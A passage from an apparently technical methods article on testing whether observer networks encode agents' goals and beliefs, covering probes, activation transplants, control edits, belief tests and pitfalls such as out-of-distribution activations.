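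Mini and colleagues also set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze. They call these channels goal representations. But the channels show where the cheese is, which is information about the maze as much as about the agent's goal. Subtracting the cheese's contribution to the activations often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The edits therefore make the agent behave as if the cheese had moved or vanished. Showing a change of goal would require a maze with two kinds of prize and an edit that redirects the agent from one to the other while both stay in place.

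Bush and colleagues' edits changed the agent's plan. In levels with a short and a long route, they marked the squares of the short route as ones the agent would never enter, and added a direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layer edited. After random edits of a similar size, it did so in 28 to 34 per cent, so without that control a weak edit could have looked like a partial success. A goal code should still work in a level with different walls, but this edit would make no sense there because it marks particular squares.

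Predictions made after an edit also need to be compared with a correct answer. Doering and colleagues built a structured network with a separate estimate of what a pedestrian likes, and they replaced that estimate halfway through a walk. A hand-made preference for another type of place raised the predicted probability of that type by 34 percentage points on average, and a preference averaged from the network's own estimates raised it by about 15. They then gave the simulated pedestrian the same new preference and let it choose again. The network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's choice in 9 to 22 per cent of cases, compared with about 4 per cent for a random pick from the 24 places. Even a perfect network would often miss, because the pedestrian chooses partly at random. Still, agreement was much weaker than the shifts in probability might suggest.

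*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends comparing an edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. It also recommends checking that the edit produces the intended sequence of events as well as the intended next output. In this case, a transplant from a second agent that also wants pink should leave the prediction unchanged. For agents that play games, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one altered action changes the history on which later decisions depend. Researchers therefore have to let the game continue after the edit instead of looking only at the next move.

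### Step 5: change the walls or block the object

A transplant could succeed because the code labels a policy. The network might have learned to label one kind of agent "type 7" and to store a set of moves for it. Replacing "type 7" with "type 8" would then redirect the predicted path to green in any layout like those in training.

Adding new walls can separate goal tracking from behavioural regularity. If the shortest route to green now begins with a step away from it, a network that combines a goal with the layout should predict the detour, while one with stored moves should predict the old first step. The obstacles must differ from those in training, because a network can also store moves for familiar detours. They must also be hard enough to require planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) criticises simple test levels like Bush and colleagues' because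 most don't require long-term planning, and tests its own probes on levels that an agent can't solve greedily.

Blocking an agent's preferred object tests whether the network represents what the agent wants or only what it last took. Suppose an agent prefers the pink object, but a wall forces it to take the green one. If the network represents the agent's goal, a probe should still decode pink afterwards, and the network should predict that the agent will take pink once the wall is gone. If it represents only the last object taken, both the decoded object and the predicted one would be green.

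If a "policy label" passes all these tests, it is equivalent to a goal variable for this purpose, because it combines with new layouts to give the right prediction. The maze agent's code would only partly pass. Mini and colleagues could redirect the agent to some places but not others, and had less success the farther the target was from the agent's usual path to the top-right corner.

### Testing for beliefs

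A test for a belief variable should separate the agent's belief from the true state of the world. Suppose an object is in one of two boxes and the agent is right about which one in 80 per cent of trials. A probe that reads the object's true position scores 80 per cent as a probe for belief. It is wrong on every trial where the agent's belief is false, so only those trials should count.

An overall score can be misleading. Doering and colleagues' network correctly estimated whether a pedestrian believed a place was open or closed 76.1 per cent of the time. But no pedestrian believed more than 5 of the 24 places were closed, so answering "open" every time would have been right at least 79 per cent of the time. Editing the network's estimates to mark the pedestrian's destination as closed halfway through the walk lowered the predicted probability of that destination by only 1.5 to 2.4 percentage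 points on average.

Even a false belief can coincide with a simpler cue. In the Sally-Anne story, Sally believes the marble is where it started. A test can separate belief from starting location by having an object start in box 1, move to box 2 while the agent watches, and then move to box 3 unseen. The agent now believes the object is in box 2, but that is also where the agent last saw it. If the agent then opens box 2 and finds it empty, the agent no longer believes the object is there, although box 2 is still where the agent last saw it.

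Beliefs also matter when testing for goals, because an agent with a mistaken map may seem to wander when it is heading straight for where it thinks its target is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore decodes a navigating model's map of its surroundings and judges its behaviour against both that map and the actual surroundings.

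### What each pattern of results permits

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The probe scores 90, 50 and 10 per cent as the sides change | It reads the side. A probe trained with random sides might still find a goal code. |
| It stays near 100 per cent, but scores 50 when the next move is the same for both goals | It reads the predicted move. An earlier layer might still hold a goal code. |
| It passes with matched moves, but does as well on raw inputs or an untrained network | The history gives the goal away, and there is no sign that training produced a code for it. |
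| It beats every control, but transplants change nothing | The network stores information about the goal there, but may not use it. |
| Transplants change predictions no more than random edits do | The edit may only have disrupted the network. |
| Transplants make the predicted path copy the donor agent's route | The code stands for a route. |
| Transplants turn the path to the other object, but only in familiar layouts | The code may be a label for a policy. |
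| Transplants turn the path to the other object round new walls, and the code survives forced choices | The network has a goal variable for these agents and layouts. |
| A belief probe is right when beliefs are true and wrong when they are false | It reads the true state of the world. |
| No probe succeeds, but predictions are right in every transfer test | The predictions favour goal tracking. The code may be in another layer or format. |

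### What can still mislead

A linear probe can miss a goal that the network stores in a nonlinear form, while a more flexible method can find a goal that the network doesn't represent. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the second problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, using a popular type of intervention test. In these tests, researchers learn a mapping between a network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. They then swap the value of a variable between two inputs and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, language models with random weights got a perfect score on the intervention test even though they couldn't do the task.

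A researcher with a flexible enough mapping could "find" a goal variable in any observer. Choosing a simple type of mapping in advance and running the whole procedure on an untrained network both help guard against this. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler as a language model trained, so the complexity required may be informative.

A network can spread a code over many units and hold several copies of it. In the maze network, editing all 11 cheese channels redirected the agent slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese. If an edit fails, the network may be relying on a copy that the researchers haven't found, or it may have a goal code that it doesn't use, like the language models that encoded what a sender wanted but often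 didn't act on it. Editing every layer in turn, or several at once, can help tell these cases apart.

Edits can also push activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. If an edit combines the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point, the result lies about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. So even a transplant between two real agents can create a combination the network never produces by itself.

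An edit that produces unnatural activations is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But Grant and colleagues built examples in which such activations triggered normally inactive pathways, and the network still behaved as the researchers' hypothesis predicted. An edit could therefore turn the predicted path towards green by activating a part of the network that plays no role in its ordinary predictions. They propose an extra training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, which they describe as a first step.

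The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a check for this problem. It fits a bell curve to a component's normal activations, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far an edited activation a lies from the centre:

D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean, and the library's default of flagging anything above 2 is sensible. In eight dimensions, however, about 86 per cent of unedited activations would have a D above 2 if they followed a normal distribution. For an embedding the size of ToMnet's, it would be better to measure D for a set of unedited activations and flag only edits with a higher D than nearly all of them.

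No probe can recover differences in reward that never affect behaviour. If two agents have different reward functions but act alike in every layout, a probe trained to tell them apart should score 50 per cent even on a perfect observer. Researchers should therefore give two agents different goal labels only if the agents would act differently in some of the layouts the observer sees.
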